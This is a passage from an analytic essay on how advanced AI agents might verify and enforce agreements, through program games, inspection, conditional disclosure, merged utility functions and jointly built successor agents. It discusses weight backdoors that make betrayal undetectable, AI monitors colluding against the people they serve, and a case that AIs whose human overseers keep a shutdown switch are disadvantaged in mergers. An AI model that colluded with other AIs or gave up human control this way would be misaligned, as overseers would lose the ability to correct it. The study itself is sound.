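This result should reassure B very little, because A builds its own program and so can do more than label examples. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into a model's weights in 2024, and that Christiano and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper that backdoors can be impossible to defend against when the attacker chooses the model's function freely. The defender also needs examples of the trigger to learn from. Companies can collect them by deliberately attacking their own models or investigating incidents, but B might not see an example until A betrays it.

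The agents could prevent the random numbers from being doctored by drawing them jointly, with each side contributing some. This requires them to be present when the program is made, so inspecting a finished program gives weaker assurance than watching its construction.

### How much the agents need to see

B will never understand A's program completely, so it matters whether partial understanding is enough. Duclaux and colleagues study this with a version of the program game in which each program receives only a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each.

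Their main theorem describes when such information is useless. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it could replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player chooses. If both players can do this, the program game's pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises over which program to submit, have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

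If both programs cooperate, A can replace its program with one that defects but looks the same to B's program. B's program still cooperates, so A gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium regardless of how much information each has about the other.

The argument applies to each player separately, so one opaque agent is enough to prevent cooperation here. If only A has undetectable deviations, A defects in every pure equilibrium, and B does better to defect too than to cooperate and get −1. B gains nothing by showing A its code if A's code stays hidden. No amount of information about A helps B unless it reveals how A will act. An undetectable backdoor would have much the same effect as a lookalike program, because A could switch from keeping the agreement to breaking it without changing anything B can see.

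Duclaux and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what happens between complete blindness and complete transparency. They used eight programs and the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as above. One program always cooperates, and one always defects. Two, DUPOC and its counterpart that cooperates by default, search for proofs. The other four simulate the opponent against test programs and respond to what it does. One of these copies whatever the opponent does to the program that always cooperates.

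The researchers calculated the equilibria among these eight programs and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. When every program could identify its opponent with certainty, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in each. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, each player chose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9.

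The experiment then varied two quantities. The *transparency level* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Eight equally likely programs give three bits of uncertainty, which three yes-or-no questions can resolve, so a level of 0.48 means that the information removes 1.44 bits on average. *Caution* is the minimum probability that the opponent passes a program's usual test for the program to cooperate. A program with caution 0.8 applies the test to each possible opponent and cooperates if those that pass have a combined probability of at least 0.8.

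The information also came in two forms. Programs had more trouble telling apart opponents that behave alike in one form, and opponents whose code looks alike in the other. The table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
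| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With information about behaviour and caution 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 full cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level, but no simulated population ended there once full cooperation was possible. Below the thresholds, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

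The bottom row of the table follows from the experiment's design. At any level below 1, the information leaves every program possible, including the one that always defects, so a program that demands certainty never gets it. This row may be the most relevant to superintelligent agents, because an agent that could lose everything through one mistake would have good reason to set its caution close to 1, where it needs nearly complete transparency. A less cautious agent can also lose its protection. With partial information, DUPOC can cooperate with a defector, which it never does when it knows exactly which program it faces.

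The 0.48 figure depends on the experiment's assumptions, so it can't be taken as the amount of transparency that real agents need. Both players know in advance the list of eight short programs that can be submitted, whereas a real opponent could submit a program that nobody had thought of. The players are also equally cautious and have equally good information. That information always depends on the program actually submitted, so the experiment assumes there are no faked code or hidden machines.

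The thresholds also depend on an unresolved question in logic. Some outcomes depend on whether a program can prove, within its limit on proof length, that another program's search of the same length fails. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it cannot. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

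Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation mainly as a danger, because AI systems that people set to check one another might collude instead. If their result carries over to such systems, the openness that helps groups' agents keep the peace would also help them act together against the groups they serve.

### What inspection gives away

An agent that opens its program to prove what it will do also reveals its plans, its weak points and the worst terms it would accept. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem explains most failures to limit weapons. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that it gives the other side too large a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

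In their model, A monitors and B might arm in secret. Each period, arming costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Suppose that a deal gives B an amount *R* more than B would get without one, and that successful arming would give B an amount *G* more. With δ as the weight on the next period, B keeps the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*R* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

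The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the expected gain from arming minus its cost.

The two requirements can conflict, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the disputed resources are worth 10 in total and war would leave A with 6 and B with 3, so peace saves 1. Successful arming would raise B's value to 9, so *G* is 6. Let λ be 0.1, *k* be 0.05 and δ be 0.9. If A detects half of all attempts, the deal must give B 0.99 of the 1 unit that peace saves, so A gains almost nothing. If A detects nine in ten, B needs only 0.60, and the deal is worth 6.40 to A. If A detects fewer than about 49 percent of attempts, no reward that A would be willing to give is enough.

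Suppose that inspectors who can detect nine attempts in ten also learn where B's forces are, and that this raises the value of war to A from 6 to 6.5. A then does better by attacking than by keeping a deal worth 6.40. Even perfect detection would raise the deal's value to only about 6.46, if everything else stayed the same. B foresees the attack and refuses the inspectors, even if it doesn't intend to arm.

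Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three historical cases that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had no weapons programme to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could count by spying. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

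Better technology doesn't necessarily make verification easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 study of how small satellites, AI and similar technologies affect arms control, argues that better monitoring tools can also improve espionage. Superintelligent inspectors would be an extreme case. A human inspector sees part of a military base for a day, whereas an agent that reads another's program has a copy of its decision-making and can search it for errors indefinitely.

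### Disclosure with conditions

One possible answer is for B to reveal its secrets only to a program that cannot misuse them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. The paper gives no numbers for the example, but the following ones fit it.

A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and each loses 0.1 if they fight. B's chance of winning is 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. A thinks there is a 0.2 chance that B is strong. A strong B expects 0.6 from war and a weak B expects 0.2, so each accepts an offer of that much but no less. If A offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak and expects 0.2 from war when B is strong, for an average of 0.68. A therefore offers 0.2, and B fights if it is strong.

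A strong B would like to prove its strength, but inspectors who assess its army will also discover which of two places is its weak point. If A made a sneak attack on the weak point, A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.2. A would lose more than 0.1 by attacking the wrong place, so it would not attack without knowing which place was weak. If B lets the inspectors in, A raises its offer to 0.6 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves B with 0.4. B can get 0.6 by fighting, so it keeps its secrets and the war goes ahead, even though both sides could have told the truth and proved it.

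With conditional disclosure, B submits a program that opens B's records to A only if A's program will offer 0.7 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, and will leave the weak point alone whatever it learns. Nobody fights, a strong B gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and A expects 0.70 instead of 0.68.

With more than two players, those who keep to the agreement share their private information with one another, but not with any player who breaks it, and use it to punish that player. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that programs that do this can sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which every player, whatever its private information, gets at least what it could expect while being punished this way. This includes every efficient outcome. Earlier results without disclosure allowed only agreements under which no player would gain by lying about its private information, which excludes some efficient outcomes.

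The programs must also avoid an endless loop, since B's disclosure depends on A's program and A's action depends on what B discloses. In the theorem, each program recognises the exact programs the others should have submitted, much as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more flexible version, based on Oesterheld's simulations that stop at random, where a player can gain at most a small amount by switching programs.

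The assumptions are demanding. Players can withhold information but cannot fake it, and their programs bind them completely. They start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and they can all see a trustworthy source of random numbers. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the result as an upper limit on cooperation and call the abilities it needs "inaccessible to current systems". In the example, A learns where the weak point is, so B is safe only if A's program controls every weapon that could strike it, for as long as the information remains useful. Conditional disclosure therefore makes it safe to share secrets only when agents can already prove what they will do.

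It also protects only secrets that A can keep outside the program it shows. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) is among the works that criticise the approach for requiring agents to reveal their strategies or source code, a requirement it calls potentially impractical. The difficulty is greatest for neural networks, whose knowledge and decision rules are mixed in the same weights. A small verified program that receives secret data separately would be much easier to show to a rival.

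Cryptography may allow an agent to bind itself to a rule without revealing it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how the designer of an auction or a similar procedure could do this. The designer publishes a message that commits her to a hidden rule. She later announces an outcome along with a second message, and a public check fails if she has departed from the rule. A and B could use the same approach to confirm that each is following a fixed program. But they would also need a proof that the hidden program keeps the peace, and for a neural network that proof is as hard to find as before.

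An agent can choose what to reveal even when every disclosure it makes is true and verified. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a small example in which A moves first and judges each option by the worst outcome that could follow. Without any disclosure, A moves right and B gets 2. If B truthfully commits to what it will do after A moves left, this rules out the worst outcome of moving left, so A moves left and B gets 3. A's guaranteed payoff also rises here, so the disclosure does not harm A. But B chose which uncertainty to remove, and it chose the one that would get A to move left.

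## Combining several utility functions into one

Two agents that stay separate have to keep checking each other for as long as their agreement lasts. Dai's proposal would end this by replacing them with a joint successor that has a *merged utility function*, a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. For groups A and B it is

U = *w*<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>U<sub>B</sub>,

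where the weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are positive and add up to 1. The successor chooses whatever gives U the highest expected value. Assume for now that the parties can build such an agent without either of them tampering with it. They still need to know what it would do with their resources, and whether both would prefer that to their alternatives.

### Why a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the main argument for adding utilities in 1955. His subject was ethics, but the theorem applies to any agent that acts for several parties. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present it with these premises:

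- Each party ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility.
- The merged agent also ranks prospects by expected utility, on a scale of its own.
- If every party finds one prospect at least as good as another, so does the merged agent. If, in addition, some party strictly prefers it, the merged agent prefers it too.

The merged agent must therefore rank prospects by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with positive weights. Harsanyi's 1955 version has a weaker third premise, which only requires the merged agent to be indifferent whenever all the parties are. The result is still a weighted sum, but some weights could be zero or negative.

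For the proof, let each party's utility range from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. Let W(*a*, *b*) be the merged agent's utility for an outcome worth *a* to A and *b* to B, with W(0, 0) = 0.

1. Consider a coin toss between an outcome worth *a* to A and *b* to B, and an outcome worth nothing to either. Compare it with a coin toss between *a* for A with nothing for B, and *b* for B with nothing for A. A expects *a*/2 from both tosses and B expects *b*/2 from both.
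2. Since both parties are indifferent between the tosses, the merged agent must be too. Therefore W(*a*, *b*) = W(*a*, 0) + W(0, *b*).
3. A is indifferent between getting *a* for certain and having a probability *a* of getting 1. If B gets nothing either way, the merged agent must again be indifferent, so W(*a*, 0) = *a* × W(1, 0). The same reasoning gives W(0, *b*) = *b* × W(0, 1).
4. Hence W(*a*, *b*) = *a* × W(1, 0) + *b* × W(0, 1), which is a weighted sum.

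This proof assumes that any outcome for A could occur together with any outcome for B, which is false if both want all the world's resources. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that other proofs of Harsanyi's original version do not need this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique.

An agent that combines utilities in some way other than a weighted sum can make choices that all the parties reject. Suppose that, to be fair, it maximizes the utility of whichever party ends up worse off. It must choose between giving each party 0.4 and tossing a coin that gives one party 1 and the other 0. It gives each party 0.4, because the toss always leaves one of them with 0. Both parties would have preferred the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. The online post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of failure to argue that an AI serving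 all of humanity should maximize a weighted sum.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derives weighted sums with a geometric argument that suits bargainers better, because it assumes nothing about the merged agent's own preferences. Each policy the successor could follow is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the parties can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a convex region. Any Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's outer edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights, and the policy maximizes the corresponding weighted sum.

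However, Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. Critch points out that a policy that maximizes only A's utility is Pareto-optimal, even though B would never agree to it.

### A weight means nothing without a scale

Multiplying all of B's utilities by 100 changes none of B's choices, because the ranking of prospects stays the same. But it changes what a successor that weights A and B equally would do, since B's utilities now count a hundred times as much in the sum. The parties could cancel the change by dividing B's weight by 100. They therefore can't infer anything from a weight of 0.6 about how well A will do until they have fixed the unit of each scale.

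An obvious way to fix the units is to set each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but this can put a party at a disadvantage for fearing an outcome that nobody is proposing. Suppose that for B, the loss in going from having nothing to some disaster is 999 times as large as the gain in going from having nothing to having everything. On the new scale, the disaster is at 0, having nothing is at 0.999 and having everything is at 1, so all the world's resources make a difference of only 0.001 to B. If A has no comparable fear, they make a difference of 1 to A, and a successor with equal weights would strongly favour A when dividing them.

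Philosophers disagree about whether Harsanyi's theorem presupposes comparisons between one person's welfare and another's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with those who think it neither presupposes nor implies them. Bargainers do not have to settle this, because their weights are terms of a deal and need not express any view about whose welfare matters more. In the examples that follow, a party values having no resources at 0 and having all of them at 1, unless stated otherwise.

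### The values handshake

The blogger Scott Alexander called this kind of merger a "values handshake". In his example, humans have built an AI designed to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one designed to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single superintelligence that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a ratio of 60 to 40. Neither risks total defeat, and both avoid the destruction of a war, including any scorched-earth tactics the loser might use. They also avoid the risk that the winner would be too weak to resist a third party.

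Weights equal to the chances of winning do not by themselves produce a fair division. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of resources, A gets a share *x*, and each party's utility is its share. The merged function is then 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*), or 0.4 + 0.2*x*. This is largest when *x* is 1, so the successor gives everything to A and nothing to B. B could have expected 0.4 from a war, minus its losses from fighting, so it should refuse the handshake unless those losses would exceed 0.4.

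The result is different when extra resources matter less to a party that already has a lot. If each party's utility is the square root of its share, the successor maximizes 0.6√*x* + 0.4√(1 − *x*). It stops moving resources to A when a little more would add equally to either term, which happens when

*x* = 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.69.

A gets about 0.69 of the resources and B about 0.31. Those shares are worth 0.83 to A and 0.55 to B, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 from a war, even one that destroyed nothing. Both gain from the handshake, but a 60–40 split would require weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do give a 60–40 split if each party's utility is the logarithm of its share, but such a party regards having nothing as infinitely bad and would accept almost any terms to avoid a war. Negotiators who want particular shares therefore have to work out which weights would produce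 them, and the answer depends on the exact shape of each utility function.

With linear utilities, no weights make the successor prefer a 60–40 split. The successor gives everything to A if A's weight is above one half and everything to B if it is below. At exactly one half, every division has the same total, so the successor has no reason to choose the agreed one. Critch describes these divisions as a flat section of the edge of the region of possible outcomes. The weights can direct the successor to the flat section but not to a particular point on it, and some points may leave a party worse off than having no deal. He suggests altering the utility functions very slightly to make the edge curved. The parties could also write the chosen split into the successor as a tie-breaking rule.

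Because of a related difficulty, Dai (2008) concluded in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into one that is irrational under standard decision theory. A comment under the post on Harsanyi's theorem gives an example. One agent gets a utility of 1 if at least 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of success. Dividing the universe is useless to both, but a coin toss for all of it would give each a 50 percent chance, so both would like a successor that tosses the coin.

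A successor that maximizes expected utility can't strictly prefer the toss. The expected utility of a toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so it can't exceed both. With equal weights the successor would be indifferent between paperclips, staples and the toss, and with any other weights it would choose one side's goal.

The parties could get around this by tossing the coin first and building a successor with whichever utility function wins. This gives each the same 50 percent chance, and the successor is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Someone in the same discussion objects that such a successor does not embody the parties' joint preferences, because they had to choose the lottery themselves. I don't think that matters much for keeping the peace.

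The greater danger is that the loser will refuse to accept the result, as in Dai's example of the ten-sided die. The coin toss must therefore happen after both sides have given up control of their resources.

### When merging beats dividing the world

In the square-root example, the parties could have divided the resources 0.69 to 0.31 themselves and got exactly what the successor would give them. Merging has to offer something more to justify the risk of handing everything to a new agent.

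A merged utility function can offer groups more than dividing the world between them when they care about what happens everywhere. Suppose A and B disagree about whether to allow animal farming and how much land to leave wild. A assigns 8 points to getting its way on farming throughout the world and 2 points to getting its way on land. B assigns 2 points to farming and 8 to land. If they divide the world in half, each gets its way on both questions in its own half, which is worth 5 points to each. A successor that gives their utility functions equal weight would settle farming A's way and land use B's way everywhere, which is worth 8 points to each.

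Merging also helps when the same resources can serve both sets of values. Suppose each group controls half a unit of resources. One unit of resources can produce either 1 unit of something that only its owner values or 0.8 units of something that both groups value equally, wherever it is. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B makes the shared good | B makes only its own good |
|---|---|---|
| A makes the shared good | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.9 |
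| A makes only its own good | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each group gains 0.1 by making only its own good, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.5. A successor with equal weights would make only the shared good, because a unit of it yields 0.8, compared with 0.5 for either private good. It would still do so with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. But if A's weight were above 0.8, the successor would make only A's good and leave B with nothing. A party with a small chance of winning a war should therefore be wary of weights based on each side's chance of winning, even when the gains from cooperation are large.

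Alexander mentions two further advantages of merging. If some resources are better for making paperclips and others for thumbtacks, the merged agent can put each to its best use without any trading. It can also present a united front to outsiders. Separate agents could get most of these benefits from trade and alliances. A and B could write a treaty covering farming and land use, but each would have to monitor what the other did in its own half of the world. A merger removes the need to monitor and enforce such agreements.

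Merging adds little for groups that care only about their own zones. If A and B each want to live by their own customs on their own land, a partition gives both what they want. They would still have to agree on a border and perhaps on a common defence, but not on a common utility function. Merging could make B less secure. With linear utilities and weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the successor would move all of B's resources to A's zone, whereas a partition that both sides respected would leave those resources with B.

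Real groups would probably have both kinds of wishes. People mostly want good lives for themselves and those close to them, but they often have moral and religious convictions about what strangers do far away. Separate zones for most purposes, with a joint agent for a few worldwide questions, might suit them better than a complete merger.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem, as stated above, assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If they disagree, a successor with fixed weights can miss deals that both would prefer. Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between its two owners, A and B. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but A is 90 percent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and B is 90 percent sure that it will see a green one.

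If the robot halves the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to A when it sees red and to B when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. A robot that applies fixed weights after seeing the cake can't match this policy. If A's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot halves the cake. Outside that range, the same owner gets all of it whatever the colour.

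The weights have to move with the evidence. Before the robot acts, a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two owners' expected utilities, each calculated with that owner's own probabilities. For each possible observation *o*, the part of the sum that depends on what the robot does after seeing *o* is

*w*<sub>A</sub>P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) × E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub> | *o*] + *w*<sub>B</sub>P<sub>B</sub>(*o*) × E<sub>B</sub>[U<sub>B</sub> | *o*].

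Here P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability A gave to the observation, and E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub> | *o*] is the utility A would expect after learning it. The robot can choose its response to each observation separately, so once it has seen *o* it should maximize this expression. In effect, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to the observation. If the parties gave it the same probability, the ratio of the weights stays the same, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

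For example, suppose that A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. If the event occurs, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling. If it does not occur, they become 0.125 and 0.875. Each party, using its own probabilities, expects its weight to rise from 0.5 to about 0.69 on average, so both find the arrangement attractive in advance, although one party's weight is certain to fall.

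The loser may then want to leave. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, suggest that contracts which settle bets openly could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to honour them. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested how the losing side's prospects change while such an agent acts. Their agent moved across a simulated grid on behalf of two parties who wanted it to reach different goals. The first party believed that every move would succeed, while the second believed that each move would fail with probability 0.2 and send the agent to an unintended square.

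In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for the second party's goal. Each success multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so after eight successes it had grown about sixfold. The agent then turned towards the first party's goal, and the expected reward of the second party, which had thought its chances were good, fell sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

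They also ran the agent in a world where moves could fail. The first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so that party's weight fell to zero. No later evidence could restore it, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. A group that enters such a merger should therefore avoid complete certainty about anything the successor might observe.

These results assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Superintelligent agents that shared all their evidence might have few disagreements left to bet on. But sharing evidence is itself subject to bargaining, and Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight for information. He also warns that parties may have reasons to misreport their beliefs and utilities.

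Dai responded differently when a commenter raised Critch's argument under Dai's post on easy coordination. He expected AIs to adopt decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that agents using such a procedure could merge into another agent that uses it. He suspected that *updateless decision theory*, his earlier proposal, might already qualify, setting aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its starting point and follows it, instead of re-evaluating its options after each observation. Dai added that he had not spent much time on the question.

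In the cake example, a robot that chose its whole policy in advance could give each owner's expected utility a fixed weight of one half. It would choose the bet, which scores 27, over halving the cake, which scores 20. Keeping the weights fixed makes the successor's decision procedure simpler, but it does nothing to reduce A's temptation to back out, because A still gets no cake if the robot sees green.

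### Agents without explicit utility functions

All of this assumes that each agent has a utility function to contribute. Another commenter under Dai's post objected that even an AI that behaves as if it were maximizing utility might have its values encoded in a neural network in a form that is difficult to write down.

Dai replied that the agents could combine their values without writing them down, by isolating the parts of their networks that encode those values and building a successor that maximizes a weighted average of the outputs. He conceded that they would probably have to look inside those parts to settle the weights. The agents cannot compare an output of 7 from one network with an output of 3 from another until they know what the numbers represent. They would also have to verify that each part contained its owner's values, which is as hard as any other task of interpreting a neural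 network.

The values might also be so entangled with the rest of the network that no one could separate them. Dai answered that AIs with separable values could probably be almost as intelligent, and would outcompete the others because they could merge. He later added that self-improving AIs would likely end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit representation of their values. This would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in their values, and make coordination easier.

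That prediction concerns competitive pressure, and mathematics alone does not guarantee it. The post *there are no coherence theorems* disputes the claim that any agent that does not act like an expected-utility maximizer must waste resources, arguing that none of the theorems usually cited for this claim establishes it. Another post, *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, asks whether maximizing expected utility might be just one of several stable forms that a mind can grow into. Dai's own example of rational agents that prefer an "irrational" successor also gives some reason for doubt, because their wish to merge leads them away from maximizing expected utility. Even if competition eventually favours agents with explicit utility functions, the groups might need to make peace long before then.

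Dai's last reply was that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise between their own. This seems possible, but Harsanyi's theorem would no longer apply, and the parties would have no weights to agree on or check. They would need another way to describe the compromise, exact enough for each side to tell whether the successor would honour it. Dai thought that AIs with simple values, such as one that only wants paperclips, would find both routes easier, and he considered this bad news. An agent representing the complicated and partly unstated wishes of a human group would be at a disadvantage.

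## Building a joint successor and handing over control

Once two agents have settled what a joint successor should value, each still has to make sure the new agent will pursue those values and the other party really gives up its resources. Dai's 2008 post *trade or merge?*, which proposed such successors, starts from a comparison with companies. Two firms that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but raises *agency costs*, the losses when the people who run an organisation serve their own interests instead of the owners'.

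Dai thought AIs could escape this drawback. A firm has to supervise its managers for as long as it exists, but AIs only need to check that their successor will pursue the agreed utility function while they are building it. Suppose two separate agents use *m* units of resources in every period to monitor each other, and building a successor would take *K* units once. If they value resources in each period at 0.9 times those in the period before, the monitoring is equivalent to using 10*m* units now, so merging takes fewer resources when *K* is below 10*m*. At 0.99 the limit is 100*m*, so more patient agents would merge even if building the successor took many more resources. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

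He also claimed that checking a new agent during its construction is much easier than finding out what code an existing one runs. A participant in the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* gives a reason. When B inspects A, A controls the surroundings and has every incentive to deceive, and B may use the visit to spy. If they build a new agent on neutral ground, they have equal control, and neither has to reveal its own program. A decoy network or a faked program works because A prepared it before B arrived, which A cannot do with a machine that does not exist yet.

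Dai's claim is less convincing when the successor is a large neural network. B can watch the construction to learn which program the successor runs, but still has to predict what that program will do. Another participant in the same discussion argues that whatever makes it hard for people to give an AI the right goals would also make it hard for two agents to build one that both trust. Superintelligent agents that had redesigned themselves without losing their goals would already have solved this problem, but agents produced only by training might not have.

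### Construction under mutual watch

Tim Freeman proposed a way for A to prove to B that it runs a particular program without anyone inspecting the old A, and Dai took up the idea. A agrees to let a new agent replace it. Both parties watch the new agent being built and see that it runs that program. A then gives the new agent all its resources and shuts down. B never learns what the old A was running and doesn't need to, because the old program no longer controls anything.

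In 2009 Dai pointed out that this becomes a merger if B also hands its resources to the new agent and shuts down. The new agent is then a joint successor. He called the technique *secure joint construction* and proposed that AIs use it to enforce agreements without a court or a trusted third party. It has four steps.

1. The agents exchange proposals until they agree on the successor's program.
2. They build the successor at a site that both can observe, and each checks that it runs the agreed program.
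3. Each agent transfers its resources to the successor.
4. Both original agents shut down.

Dai compared this to two people who program a robot together, give it everything they own, and die. The robot then carries out their agreement even though neither of them is there to insist on it.

The parties must find a deal before the procedure can enforce it, and a party will refuse any design that leaves it worse off than staying separate. Dai described such a case in his second 2008 post. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility, and the contents are worth 3 to each. Each AI is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a probability of 0.45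 and value a try at only 1.35, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

They could solve the problem by programming the successor to try both combinations. By 2009 Dai no longer thought the successor should simply average its makers' beliefs and utilities. He instead treated its program as the outcome of a negotiation, so the program has to offer each side enough to make it join.

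### Who transfers first

The transfer could bring back the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the successor starts carrying out the joint plan as soon as it receives anything. If A transfers and B does not, the successor treats B as a partner while B takes advantage of it. A then gets −1 and B gets 3, as if A had cooperated and B had defected. A commenter compared the two agents to people on the telephone who agree to hang up on the count of three.

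Dai's answer was to make the successor's behavior depend on which sides have transferred their resources. If only one side has, the successor acts exactly as that side would have acted. It carries out the joint plan only once both have. The table gives A's payoff first and assumes that the two sides defect against each other whenever the merger fails.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
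|---|---|---|
| Both transfer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only A transfers | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only B transfers | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Neither transfers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With the safeguard, A loses nothing by transferring control first and gains 2 if B follows. So the agents don't have to transfer control at the same time, which would be hard to arrange between parties that distrust each other.

But a successor that can act exactly as A would has to contain A's program or something equivalent, and B watches it being built. B could learn A's plans and weaknesses and then withdraw from the merger. The agents could avoid this by having the successor return A's resources if B has not transferred its own by an agreed date. A would have to keep running until then to receive them. Leaving shutdown until last also addresses the worry that one agent might only pretend to shut down, since an agent that has really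 given up everything can do little harm.

Other participants suggested transferring in instalments. If each agent hands over a hundredth of its resources at a time and stops when the other does, neither risks losing more than that. This only limits the loss from a betrayal, whereas Dai's safeguard removes it. But unlike that safeguard, instalments don't require the successor to know how either agent would have acted.

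An off switch held by one group would undermine the transfer. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that an AI that lets people shut down both it and its successors seemingly could not merge with an AI that doesn't. A's group would have power over everything B had contributed if it could still switch off the successor, so B would insist that A's group give up the switch or that B's own group get one too. Dai worried that AIs under human control would then be less able to compete, because they could not join mergers open to other AIs.

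### Why merging and code-reading allow the same agreements

Dai conjectured that secure joint construction allows exactly the same cooperation as reading each other's code. He reasoned that agents that could read each other's code would probably adopt the same decision procedure, and that machines running one procedure amount to a single machine spread over several places. Participants in the discussion that followed restated the conjecture as a comparison between two games and proved it for two players.

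In the *merge game*, A and B each submit a joint plan for what both of them will do in some ordinary game, and a fallback for themselves. If the two plans are identical, the successor carries out the plan. If they differ, each player uses its fallback.

A joint plan can use one random draw to settle both players' actions. Suppose A and B both want a throne. If both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. If only one claims it, that one gets 1 and the other gets 0. If neither does, both get 0. If they decide independently, each claiming the throne with the same probability, the best probability is 1/4, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.125. If they instead toss one fair coin to decide who claims it, they never fight, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5.

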